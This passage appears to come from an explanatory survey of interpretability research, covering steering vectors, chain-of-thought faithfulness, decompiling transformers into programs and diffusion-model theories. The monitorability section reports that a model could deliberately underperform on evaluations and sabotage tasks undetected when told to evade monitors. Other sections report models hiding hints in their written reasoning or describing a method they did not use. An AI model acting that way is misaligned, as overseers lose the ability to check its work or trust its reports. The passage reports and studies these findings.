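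Lippl and colleagues tested six vectors on travelling-salesperson problems. In the main comparison, they put some randomly generated routes at the start of Phi-4's response, then let it continue with a vector added. They tried six layers and a range of strengths. These are the largest effects they found on four of their measures, relative to the model's normal behaviour:

| Vector | Share of nearest-neighbour routes | Number of different routes | Verification words | Comparison words |
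|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | +56.1% | +72.0% | +104.3% | +125.6% |
| Generate a route | +4.8% | +143.9% | +25.0% | +12.2% |
| Compute a distance | +22.2% | +36.5% | +198.9% | +79.3% |
| Produce the final answer | +23.2% | +34.8% | +82.6% | −37.8% |
| Compare or verify, first cluster | +37.9% | +43.6% | +655.4% | +1,103.7% |
| Compare or verify, second cluster | +29.5% | +48.4% | +706.5% | +526.8% |

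The increases are proportional, so if 20 of every 100 routes were initially nearest-neighbour routes, a 56.1% increase would bring the number to about 31.

The vector for computing a distance also moved the first distance calculation 86.5% earlier in the text, and the final-answer vector moved the answer 81.5% earlier. On every measure, the largest effect came from a vector whose label matched the behavior being measured. Subtracting the distance vector made the model less likely to calculate a distance, which is evidence that the vector is related to that operation.

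### How far steering supports the explanation

Each number in the table is the best of many attempts, and the numbers in a single row can come from different layers and strengths. Choosing the largest of many noisy results makes effects look bigger than they are. Lippl and colleagues therefore also ran all six vectors at layer 17 with a strength of 1.25:

| Vector | Behaviour it should increase | Largest effect | Effect at the fixed setting |
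|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of nearest-neighbour routes | +56.1% | +0.7% |
| Generate a route | Number of different routes | +143.9% | +58.4% |
| Compare or verify, first cluster | Comparison words | +1,103.7% | +30.5% |
| Compare or verify, second cluster | Verification words | +706.5% | −26.1% |

They write that the nearest-neighbour vector is the only exception to a reliable pattern, and that it works better at slightly earlier layers. That may be true, but their verification results are also an exception, because all six vectors reduced the number of verification words at the fixed setting. The effects on distance calculations and final answers were much more reliable.

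The vectors can also disrupt the rest of the model's work. At the setting that most increased comparison words, the first compare-or-verify vector reduced the number of different routes the model wrote by 95.5%, though the model still had the random routes to compare. The distance vector, at its own best setting, eliminated new routes. An injection this strong may interrupt a procedure instead of triggering one of its steps.

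The nearest-neighbour vector makes distance calculations come earlier, but the distance vector doesn't lead to more nearest-neighbour routes when each vector is at its best setting. Lippl and colleagues suggest that this reflects the usual order of the steps, since a model chooses a route before it measures one. But a model that writes no new routes can't write any nearest-neighbour routes, so the order of the steps may not explain the result.

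The vectors seem to do more than make certain words more likely. To test this, Lippl and colleagues added them at the very end of the residual stream, where no later layer could process them, and subtracted the largest resulting effect from the original effect. For nearest-neighbour routes, 33.2 percentage points of the original 56.1 remained, and for the number of routes, 73.9 of the original 143.9 remained. Favouring certain words could therefore account for about two fifths of the first effect and half of the second, but later layers seem to be responsible for the rest.

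They also built substitute vectors that matched only the 100 tokens each original vector most favoured. The substitute for the nearest-neighbour vector increased nearest-neighbour routes by 21.1%, compared with 56.1% for the original. But the substitute for the first compare-or-verify vector increased comparison words by 2,458.5%, more than twice as much as the original. A change in vocabulary may fully explain the original vector's effect on comparison words.

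Steering can also be unreliable in other uses. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors usually had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual examples. Steering worked better when the activation differences used to build a vector pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also attributes most failures to activation differences that vary in direction rather than in size. A model might therefore use an operation that no single vector can trigger, because it represents the operation differently in different contexts.

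Adding a vector shows what Phi-4 can do under steering, but even reliable steering would not show whether the model normally relies on that vector. Similarly, if a student checks her sum when told to, we learn that she can check sums and responds to the instruction, but not whether she would have checked it anyway. To test whether Phi-4 relies on the vector, researchers would need to remove it during ordinary reasoning and see whether the expected step disappears. Subtracting the distance vector comes closest to this test.

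An explanation would also have to cover how the operations fit together, including what makes the model look for another route, how it keeps track of the best one so far, and when it stops. Lippl and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters and groups of clusters don't always correspond to a known algorithm.

### Using a vector on another task

If primitives are general building blocks, a vector from one task should work on another. Lippl and colleagues took four vectors from responses to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and added them while Phi-4 solved travelling-salesperson problems. All four significantly increased both the share of nearest-neighbour routes and the number of different routes.

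The vectors were for verification, spatial reasoning, planning the final answer and solving equations. It isn't obvious why an equation-solving operation should make a model choose the nearest city next. The vectors may instead have made Phi-4 write more like a reasoning model in general, since producing more routes and more nearest-neighbour routes is typical of Phi-4-Reasoning.

Another experiment gives better evidence of a specific operation. Lippl and colleagues built one vector from the simple task of naming the first point on a path, and another from naming the last point. They added each vector in the middle of Phi-4's reasoning, just after it had written a route. The first-point vector made Phi-4 mention the route's first city more often (*p* < 0.000001) but not its last city, and the last-point vector did the reverse. A general increase in careful reasoning would not explain both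 results.

### Adding two operations together

Lippl and colleagues also tried to combine two operations, finding the end of a path and choosing the point with the higher reward, by adding their vectors. The combined task requires both operations. For example, one path runs B–O–Q–D–A and another runs C–W–V. The prompt lists rewards of 65 for A, 15 for V, and 75 and 45 for Y, which isn't on either path. The right answer is A, the path end with the highest reward.

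Llama-3-8B could do this only when it had examples in the prompt. Adding both vectors raised its performance without examples almost to the level it reached with them. Lippl and colleagues also tried this with Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning and several Qwen models, and it worked in some but not others.

Todd and colleagues had also found mixed results. To make GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list, they took the vector for copying the last item, added the vector for giving the first country's capital, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples. But with a vector built the same way for translating the last word into French, it was right only 6% of the time, compared with 45% with examples.

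Adding vectors can't specify the order of an algorithm's steps, because the sum of two vectors is the same in either order. Order matters in the reward task, where a model that compares all the rewards first will pick Y, while one that finds the ends of the paths first will pick A. When the combined vector works, something else in the model must put the steps in the right order or carry them out together, and the vectors don't show how.

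### How small a primitive should be

AlgEval left open how small a primitive should be. Lippl and colleagues propose a causal criterion, that a primitive should be at a level researchers can induce. The team can induce the nearest-neighbour heuristic, for example, but they think it unlikely that anyone could induce an operation that only selects the nearest neighbour of the second city.

Two laboratories could test this criterion by experiment. It rules out divisions that are too fine for the model, but not those that are too coarse. Todd and colleagues' vector for translating single words into French sometimes made GPT-J translate a whole sentence, and other researchers have used vectors to change a model's personality. Speaking French and being polite are both inducible, but neither is a minimal step in a procedure.

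The answer also depends on the method. Lippl and colleagues note that a different number of clusters could give finer or coarser primitives, and that some of theirs may divide further. An operation that doesn't respond to a vector built from 35 attention heads might still respond to a better intervention. Pylyshyn wanted the basic steps to be fixed by the system that runs them, but this test depends partly on the tools researchers use to study that system.

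### How Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning differ

The clusters are also useful without any steering. Lippl and colleagues worked out what share of a response's tokens fell into each cluster, and called the result an algorithmic fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, *f* and *g*, they added up the differences across the clusters:

*χ*(*f*, *g*) = Σ (*f*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)² / (*f*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)

If a cluster contains 4% of the tokens in one response and 1% in another, it adds 0.018 to the total.

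On travelling-salesperson problems, Phi-4 either set out to check every route or guessed a route without trying to improve it. Phi-4-Reasoning was more consistent. It tended to start with the nearest-neighbour route from city 0 and then make changes to shorten it, and it compared and checked routes far more often than Phi-4 did. The contrast was less clear on larger problems. With 13 cities, some of the nearest-neighbour clusters were more common in Phi-4's responses than in Phi-4-Reasoning's.

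For the main analysis, Lippl and colleagues used Phi-4's internal activity to cluster the responses of both Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning. The fingerprints therefore compare what the two models wrote, as Phi-4 represents it. They don't show that Phi-4-Reasoning has different internal operations from Phi-4.

The models' answers provide separate support for the nearest-neighbour account. Phi-4-Reasoning tended to be more accurate when the nearest-neighbour route from city 0 was close to the best route, even after Lippl and colleagues controlled for the number of cities. A model that starts from that route and edits it should show this pattern.

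### Whether the text shows the procedure

Many of these findings depend on the model's written reasoning, usually called its "chain of thought", so it matters whether that text is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps match the reasoning the model actually uses.

In an influential 2023 demonstration of the problem, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that hinted at a particular answer. The hint changed many of the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it in their written reasoning and gave other reasons instead, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes.

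In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested written reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes or paraphrasing it. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the right answer after some of these changes, so the text did not always determine the result. *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes from research on this subject that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single score can describe a model's faithfulness.

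Similar tests would help with the travelling-salesperson problems. Suppose a model writes out the distances for the best six-city route and is about to add them up. A researcher could change one distance from 26 to 62. If the model adds the numbers on the page, its total should rise from 195 to 231. If it still writes 195, it must have got the total in some way that the written sum doesn't show.

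Models trained to imitate a known search procedure provide a stricter test, because a program can check every step they write. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) examines models that Lehnert and colleagues had trained on mazes. The training text recorded the steps of A*, an algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to search next. The models often produced a correct path after writing an invalid search. This happened in models of every size tested, from 15 million to 175 million weights.

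*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which some models were trained on search records that didn't match their mazes. Further training that rewarded correct solutions made these models more accurate, even though very few of the searches they wrote were valid. Written steps can therefore help a model without describing a procedure that would solve the problem. The models were small and specialized, so the results don't show how often this happens in large language models.

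Models trained to reason before they answer seem more faithful than models without this training, but they aren't fully faithful. *Lie to Me* cites a study that found three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, to be substantially more faithful, though it only used hints that appealed to a user's opinion, on one set of questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* finds a similar improvement on prompts without artificial hints, but some unfaithfulness remains. In other tests, reasoning models have denied seeing a hint that they used in their answers.

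*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the view that leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. When the text omits a hint, the written steps may or may not have been part of the model's computation. For example, a model might use a hint to decide which answer to examine and then actually carry out the calculation it writes down, in which case its explanation would be incomplete but not invented.

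### When a model describes its own method

Researchers can sometimes check a model's written reasoning against its internal activity. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes experiments on the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal features for the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one.

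When given a hint about the final answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it. Suppose a user suggests that five times some cosine is 4. A model that reasons backwards will write 0.8 for the cosine, whatever its true value, and then multiply it by five. Each written step looks like part of a normal calculation, even though the model chose 0.8 to match the hint.

Anthropic also asked the model how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95. The model described column addition, including carrying the 1. But inside the model, one pathway had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic in a single pass.

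This is a different kind of failure from an unfaithful chain of thought, because the model gave its explanation after answering. The explanation could not have helped produce the 95, whereas a column addition written out beforehand could have.

The comparison depends on how much of the model's activity the researchers can see. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and the tools may introduce patterns that aren't in the model. Failing to find a calculation is therefore weaker evidence than finding a different one, as in the addition example. The method also took a few hours of human work for a prompt of tens of words, while reasoning models can write thousands of words.

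### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers also use written reasoning to watch for dangerous behaviour. The text must reveal enough for a monitor to notice a problem, but it doesn't have to describe the whole procedure. Researchers call this property monitorability. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out an important factor.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical report, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

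When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding coded reasoning in ordinary text, and thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also says Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

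Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told Astra to avoid detection, so it shows what the model can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI still plans to keep chains of thought monitorable, but says the results make it more important to develop audits that don't rely on reading them.

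## Programs and formulas that reproduce a trained model

Adding a vector to Phi-4 can make one operation more common, but it doesn't show how the operations fit together. A fuller explanation would be an explicit procedure that researchers can run in place of the model and compare with it on each input. Researchers have found such procedures for some small transformers (short programs) and some image generators (formulas).

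### A programming language for transformers

The programs are written in a language from the RASP family, which Eberle and colleagues thought couldn't yet explain real-world models. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program works on a whole sequence at once. It starts with the tokens and their positions and computes new sequences of the same length from them.

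Two operations move information between positions. *Select* compares pairs of positions and records which pairs meet a condition. *Aggregate* averages the values at the selected positions. Suppose the letters of "hey" have the values 1, 2 and 3, and each position selects all the positions before it. The "h" selects nothing and gets 0, the "e" selects the "h" and gets 1, and the "y" selects both and gets 1.5. Together, the two operations do roughly what an attention head does. Other operations change the value at each position separately, as a feedforward layer does.

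A program can reverse a word by having each position select the position equally far from the other end and copy its letter, which turns "hey" into "yeh". Most language models couldn't run this program as written, because their attention heads can't attend to later tokens.

*Tracr* (2023), by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Each sequence of values becomes part of the residual stream, each select-and-aggregate pair becomes an attention head, and the other operations become feedforward layers. Anyone who compiles a program this way knows which algorithm the network follows and can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

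*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, gave a reason to expect that training might find such programs. It uses RASP-L, a version of the language in which each position normally selects only from itself and earlier positions. It proposes that if a short program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones, an ability called length generalisation. A rule such as "find this token earlier in the text and copy the one after it" works for 100 tokens as well as for 20. A model that learned a separate rule for each position would have no rule for positions beyond those it was trained on.

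This proposal links whether a short program exists for a task to whether trained models generalise on it. A model could generalise for some other reason, so researchers still had to look for the program inside the model.

### From weights back to a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained transformers in the usual way and extracted programs from them. They first translated the whole model into a program, then simplified the program.

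The translation works because the residual stream is a sum. In the models they studied, the vector at each position starts as one vector for the token plus another for the position. Queries and keys both come from such sums, so an attention head's score for a pair of positions splits into four parts:

score = (token × token) + (token × position) + (position × token) + (position × position)

Each part becomes a select operation with its own table of numbers. The token × token table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a reader can look up how strongly an "a" attends to a "b". Its rows and columns have clear meanings, unlike most individual numbers in a model's internal vectors. Huang and colleagues treat later layers the same way, following each route by which a token or position can influence the output.

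Layer normalisation gets in the way. Before an attention or feedforward step, the model rescales the vector *x* using learned numbers *γ* and *β*:

(*x* − mean of *x*) / (spread of *x*) × *γ* + *β*

Changing any one term in the sum changes the spread, and therefore the scaling of all the other terms. Huang and colleagues replace the division with a fixed scaling, *γ*′:

(*x* − mean of *x*) × *γ*′ + *β*

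They proved that if this replacement leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, a program in D-RASP, their dialect of RASP, gives exactly the same outputs as the model. The program's variables also determine the model's residual stream at every layer, so the match covers intermediate values too. In practice, they accept models whose behaviour changes only slightly under the replacement.

The exact program is usually far too long to read, because every route through the attention heads gets its own variable. A model with one layer and four heads became a program of 56 lines, and a model with four layers and four heads became one of 16,201,616 lines.

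Most of these lines have little effect on the output. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues attach a gate to each connection. Closing the gate replaces whatever passes through it with a constant, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. They train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs similar to the original model's. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they prune large groups of routes first and split up only the groups that remain.

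The method then replaces the remaining learned tables and functions with known operations where possible, such as "select the previous position", "select the matching token" or "keep only the largest value". This worked for 34% of select operations, 30% of the tables that turn values into output scores, and 19% of feedforward operations. For the rest, people have to interpret simplified tables or sample inputs and outputs, so the explanation is only partly automated.

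Both models above had learned to find the most frequent token in a string, and pruning reduced them to the same three-line program. It averages the tokens seen so far to get each token's share, uses the shares as scores, and converts the scores to probabilities. On "abac", "a" has the largest share, so it gets the highest probability.

Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of randomly generated test inputs. A match requires the same top prediction at every position where the model was trained to give an answer. The test checks only outputs, and the simplification refits some feedforward layers, so the full translation's guarantee about intermediate values doesn't apply to the short program.

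### Copying four letters

One of the extracted programs copies a string in which no token appears twice. If the string is "dbac", the model reads a start marker, the four letters and a separator, and then has to write the letters again, followed by an end marker.

The program's first select operation finds the position just before each token. Aggregating then stores the previous token alongside the current one:

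| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start marker | d | b | a | c | separator |
| Stored previous token | none | start marker | d | b | a | c |

The second select operation looks for a position that has stored the current token as its previous token. The second aggregate operation copies the token at that position, and the program outputs it.

1. At the separator, a special rule makes the program look for the token that came after the start marker. This is "d", so it writes "d".
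2. The current token is now "d". Position 3 has "d" stored as its previous token, so the program copies the "b" from that position.
3. From "b" it finds position 4 and writes "a", and from "a" it finds position 5 and writes "c".
4. No letter came after "c" in the original string, so a built-in preference for the end marker decides the output.

The procedure requires the letters in the string to be different, but it doesn't require exactly four of them. In "dbdc", both "b" and "c" come after a "d", so the second select operation would find two matches and average them. The program therefore explains why the model should fail on strings with repeated letters and why it succeeds on longer strings without them.

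The second step is induction, which researchers had already found in language models. A copying circuit would need connections to every position where the right letter might be, but the program covers them all with one operation.

One of the less obvious programs is for a task in which the model reads a string of brackets nested at most four deep and has to say which symbols could come next. The program starts by averaging all the tokens so far. This gives proportions rather than counts, but there is always exactly one start marker, so its share corresponds to a count of one. Another opening bracket may follow if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the start marker's share. After the start marker, three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the difference is 0.4 and the limit is 0.8, so another opening bracket can follow.

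### Which models yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The models had between one and four layers. For each task, the researchers selected the model that did best on long inputs:

| Type of task | Tasks | Model generalised to longer inputs | Generalising models decompiled | Other models decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
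| Algorithmic, such as copying and sorting | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

Results on the algorithmic tasks fit the proposal about short programs very well. The method found readable programs for the models that generalised but none for the others.

The method worked less well on formal languages, where it couldn't decompile five of the 14 models that generalised. All five scored 100% on the longest inputs, so good generalisation doesn't guarantee a readable program. Layer normalisation mattered in all five. The method worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep but failed for those nested up to three deep, which suggests that the difficulty of the language wasn't the cause. Huang and colleagues say that their method could miss a short program that a model really uses. They say this seems uncommon, but five failures in 14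 make it hard to be sure.

Some of the successes also involved easy languages. One consists only of strings of 1s, and pruning removed all of the model's connections. Another requires the letters "a" to "e" in order, and its program just looks up which letters may follow the current one.

The three algorithmic tasks without generalisation were copying strings with repeated symbols, deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, and adding binary numbers. The addition model got only 50% of answers right even at the lengths it had trained on, so we can learn little about how a competent model adds from the lack of a program for this one.

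In a more informative test, Huang and colleagues used six models that were almost perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones. They tried to extract programs that had to match the models only on short inputs. Extraction now succeeded for three models but still failed for the other three, so even very accurate behaviour can come from a computation that this method can't reduce to a short program. The extracted programs couldn't explain why their models failed on long inputs, because the programs stopped matching the models there.

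Huang and colleagues also trained ten models on each of the eight algorithmic tasks that had shown generalisation, changing only the random starting conditions. Of these 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 yielded programs. The link between generalisation and short programs was strong in these experiments, but there were exceptions in both directions. On one task, copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten models generalised but only seven yielded programs. On another, finding the majority bit in three interleaved strings, two models yielded programs although none of the ten generalised.

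Nobody knows how far these results extend to large language models. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training text is so varied. They suggest that such a model might contain short programs for particular tasks, such as induction. Their method also assumes an older way of representing positions that many current models don't use. They have shown that training can produce compact, readable algorithms, but not how often this happens in models people use.

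### Why a perfect image generator would only copy

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derived a formula for some image-generating diffusion models with very little study of their internal workings. A diffusion model learns by removing random noise added to its training images. To generate a picture, it starts with pure noise and gradually removes it.

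Mathematicians can write down the best possible denoiser for any finite set of training images. Given a noisy image *x*, it returns a weighted average of the training images *x*ᵢ:

best guess = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖*x* − √*α* *x*ᵢ‖² / 2*σ*²)

Here *α* measures how much of the original image remains, and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. The weights add up to one, and a training image gets more weight the closer its faded version is to *x*.

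As the noise decreases, the weights become more unequal. Suppose *x* is slightly closer to training image A than to training image B, so that the squared distances differ by 2. When *σ*² is 0.5, A gets about seven times as much weight as B. When *σ*² is 0.1, it gets about 22,000 times as much. Each step also moves the picture closer to the image with the most weight. The process ends with an exact copy of one training image.

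A network that met its training objective perfectly would therefore never produce anything new. Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must miss the objective in some useful way. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference by adding noise to photographs that weren't in the training set. A trained network returned pictures that looked like the originals, but at low noise levels the ideal denoiser replaced each photograph with the most similar training image.

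### Building new images from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli proposed that two properties of convolutional networks, locality and translation symmetry (or equivariance), prevent them from copying their training images. These networks apply the same small filters all over an image. Locality means that each output pixel depends mainly on nearby input pixels, because the filters are small. The networks have translation symmetry because they use the same filters everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

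They then worked out the best denoiser that obeys these restrictions. It has almost the same form as the ideal denoiser, but it makes a separate calculation for each pixel. It compares the patch around that pixel with patches from the training images, gives more weight to the closest ones, and moves the pixel towards the weighted average of their central pixels. The restrictions determine which images it can produce:

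| Restrictions | What the denoiser can generate |
|---|---|
| None | Copies of training images |
| Translation symmetry only | Shifted copies of training images |
| Locality only | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches, in any position |

Distant pixels can end up matching patches from different training images because neither pixel affects the other's calculation. Nearby pixels have overlapping patches, so their matches have to be more consistent.

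Kamb and Ganguli give an example with only two training images, one all black and the other all white. The ideal denoiser can produce only these two. The restricted denoiser, if it uses patches of 3 × 3 pixels, can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. For example, it can produce a black stripe two pixels wide on a white background, because six of the nine pixels in the patch around each black pixel are black. It can't produce a single black pixel on a white background, because the other eight pixels in that patch are white. The number of possible images grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

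Real convolutional networks treat positions near the edge of an image differently, because software usually surrounds the image with zeros that the network can detect. Kamb and Ganguli's main formula therefore matches patches at an edge or corner only with training patches from the same kind of edge or corner. When they removed this cue by joining opposite edges of the image, both the formula and the trained network produced textures instead of clear handwritten digits.

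### Predicting individual images

The formula needs a patch size, which Kamb and Ganguli set by examining the trained networks. The patches were large while the image was mostly noise and shrank as details appeared. The researchers then gave the formula and a network the same starting noise and compared the finished images.

They tested two convolutional designs, ResNet and UNet. The table gives the median *r*² for each, where 1 would be a perfect match:

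| Training images | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90, using locality only |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher best results for FashionMNIST (0.94) and CIFAR10 (0.95). By either set of figures, the formula predicts which image a network will generate from a particular sample of noise. This is much harder than predicting what its images look like on average.

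The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the formula often did the same from the same noise. Towards the end of the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere. This explains a well-known fault in AI-generated images, though the test used small convolutional networks.

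Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with one such model trained on CIFAR10. The median *r*² fell to 0.77 over 100 images, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. In the largest group of images, the model seemed to have turned the formula's mosaic into a recognisable object on a smoother background. The formula doesn't explain how attention does this. A theory can also be wrong about how the model generates images and still reach a moderate *r*², as the ideal denoiser did.

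Kamb and Ganguli call their theory completely mechanistically interpretable. This is true of the formula, since anyone can trace a pixel back to the training patches that influenced it, but it is less clearly true of the network. The formula searches the training images at every step, while a trained network has only its weights and must get similar results in another way. In Marr's terms, the formula gives an algorithm for the whole sequence of denoising steps that generates an image. Within each step, it describes the function that the network approximates, but not how the layers compute it. Huang and colleagues' programs cover much simpler tasks, but the lines of those programs come from the model's attention heads and feedforward layers.

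### Whether locality comes from the network or the images

Lukoianov and colleagues accept that locality helps diffusion models produce new images, but dispute Kamb and Ganguli's explanation of where it comes from. They point out that the theory can't predict the patch size, which has to be taken from a trained network. They add that transformers generate new images without built-in locality, and that even a UNet can usually use information from the whole image.

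They argue that networks learn locality from the training images. In ordinary photographs, nearby pixels tend to have similar values, so they are the most useful guide to what a noisy pixel should be. To test this, Lukoianov and colleagues used the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that only takes weighted sums of pixels. It breaks an image down into the main patterns of variation in the training set and multiplies each pattern by

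*λ*² / (*λ*² + *σ*²)

where *λ*² is the pattern's variance across the training images. If the noise variance is 1, the filter keeps 90% of a pattern with variance 9 but only about 9% of a pattern with variance 0.1. Nothing in the filter forces it to be local. But when Lukoianov and colleagues calculated which input pixels affect each output pixel, the results closely matched those for trained networks of different designs.

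The patterns also differed between image datasets. On CIFAR10, both the filter and the networks relied on nearby pixels. On centred photographs of faces, a pixel in one eye could also depend on pixels in the other eye, because the two eyes tend to look alike. A square patch around the first eye would leave out those pixels.

Lukoianov and colleagues' best evidence comes from an experiment in which they edited the training images so that chosen pixels in different places became correlated. The edits were too slight for people to notice, but networks trained on the edited images became sensitive to those distant pixels. The built-in properties of a convolutional network can't explain this sensitivity, because the edits changed only the images.

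They also compared how well different formulas predicted a UNet's output. The Wiener filter did better than all the recent formulas based on the ideal denoiser, including Kamb and Ganguli's. Combining the two approaches worked best. The combined formula replaces Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with regions calculated from the training images, so it doesn't need a patch size from a trained network.

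A good match to a network's output doesn't guarantee good pictures. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) finds that the Wiener filter's images are better than the ideal denoiser's but have exaggerated colours. It also finds that two well-known trained networks produce very similar images, which fits the view that much of the result comes from the data. But it cites a bias in the training process as another possible cause of new images.

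Kamb and Ganguli's own results suggest that both the network and the data matter. Their ResNet could use at most a 17 × 17 region of a 32 × 32 image at each step, so its design imposed some locality. When they trained both networks on faces, the formula with translation symmetry predicted the ResNet better, while the formula with locality alone predicted the UNet better. The images were the same, so the difference must have come from the networks or their training. But of the four sets of images, the UNet seemed to use exact positions only on the faces, where eyes and mouths appear in similar places.

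Lukoianov and colleagues leave some room for this view in their revised abstract, where they write that a network's design affects the quality of its images but that its main role is to capture patterns of locality already in the data. The disagreement matters most for predicting what a network will do with new training data. If the design fixed the patch size, a formula calibrated on one set of images should work on another. The experiments with faces and edited images suggest that researchers would have to recalibrate the formula on the new images.

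## Whether a model follows an algorithm or a collection of heuristics

Huang and colleagues extracted short programs from many small transformers, but rarely from the ones that failed on longer inputs. Perhaps those models had no short program. The same could be true of large language models, since training rewards good predictions and doesn't require a simple method. A model might contain thousands of narrow rules, each helpful on some inputs, and no procedure that is shorter or more general than the rules. Researchers call this a bag of heuristics. A complete explanation of such a model would be a list of rules that is probably too long for anyone to use.

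### Can anyone summarise a trained network?

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) puts this objection in terms of compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. People have long tried to write one, but any short list leaves out many minor rules that matter when taken together. A network that plays Go well has to hold all that detail in its weights.

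Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of networks that deal with the everyday world, which is full of facts that don't follow from any principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often carry them, and a famous song mentions red ones. Engineers had struggled to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand even the compressed versions.

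They also doubt the comparison with physics that kripken later made. Temperature and pressure can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each brain cell, however, may be unique and may carry traces of everything that has happened to the animal. The weights of a trained network seem more like brain cells than gas atoms.

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people understand a network best through its architecture, training objective and learning rule, all of which fit on a few pages. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) replies that more compact descriptions of the trained network may still exist, and that Lillicrap and Kording's description relies on a training set that is far from compact.

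Knowing the recipe (the architecture, objective and learning rule) also isn't always enough to predict which mechanism a network will learn, or which mistakes it will make on long sequences. Li and colleagues could change which of two state-tracking mechanisms a network learned just by changing the order of its training examples.

Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. If nobody can, they suggest looking for a proof that such a summary is impossible. Their argument depends on the task being complicated, but addition is more like tic-tac-toe, because one page of instructions covers every case. If language models have no compact procedure even for addition, the complexity of the world can't explain why.

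### Thousands of rules for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in the language models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =", without worked examples or extra training on arithmetic. The numbers in the problems went up to 300, and every answer was a single token. Llama3 also reads 226 as one token, so its input doesn't separate the digits.

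Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to find a circuit. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where feedforward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations and calculated

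faithfulness = (*N*(circuit) − *N*(nothing)) / (*N*(model) − *N*(nothing))

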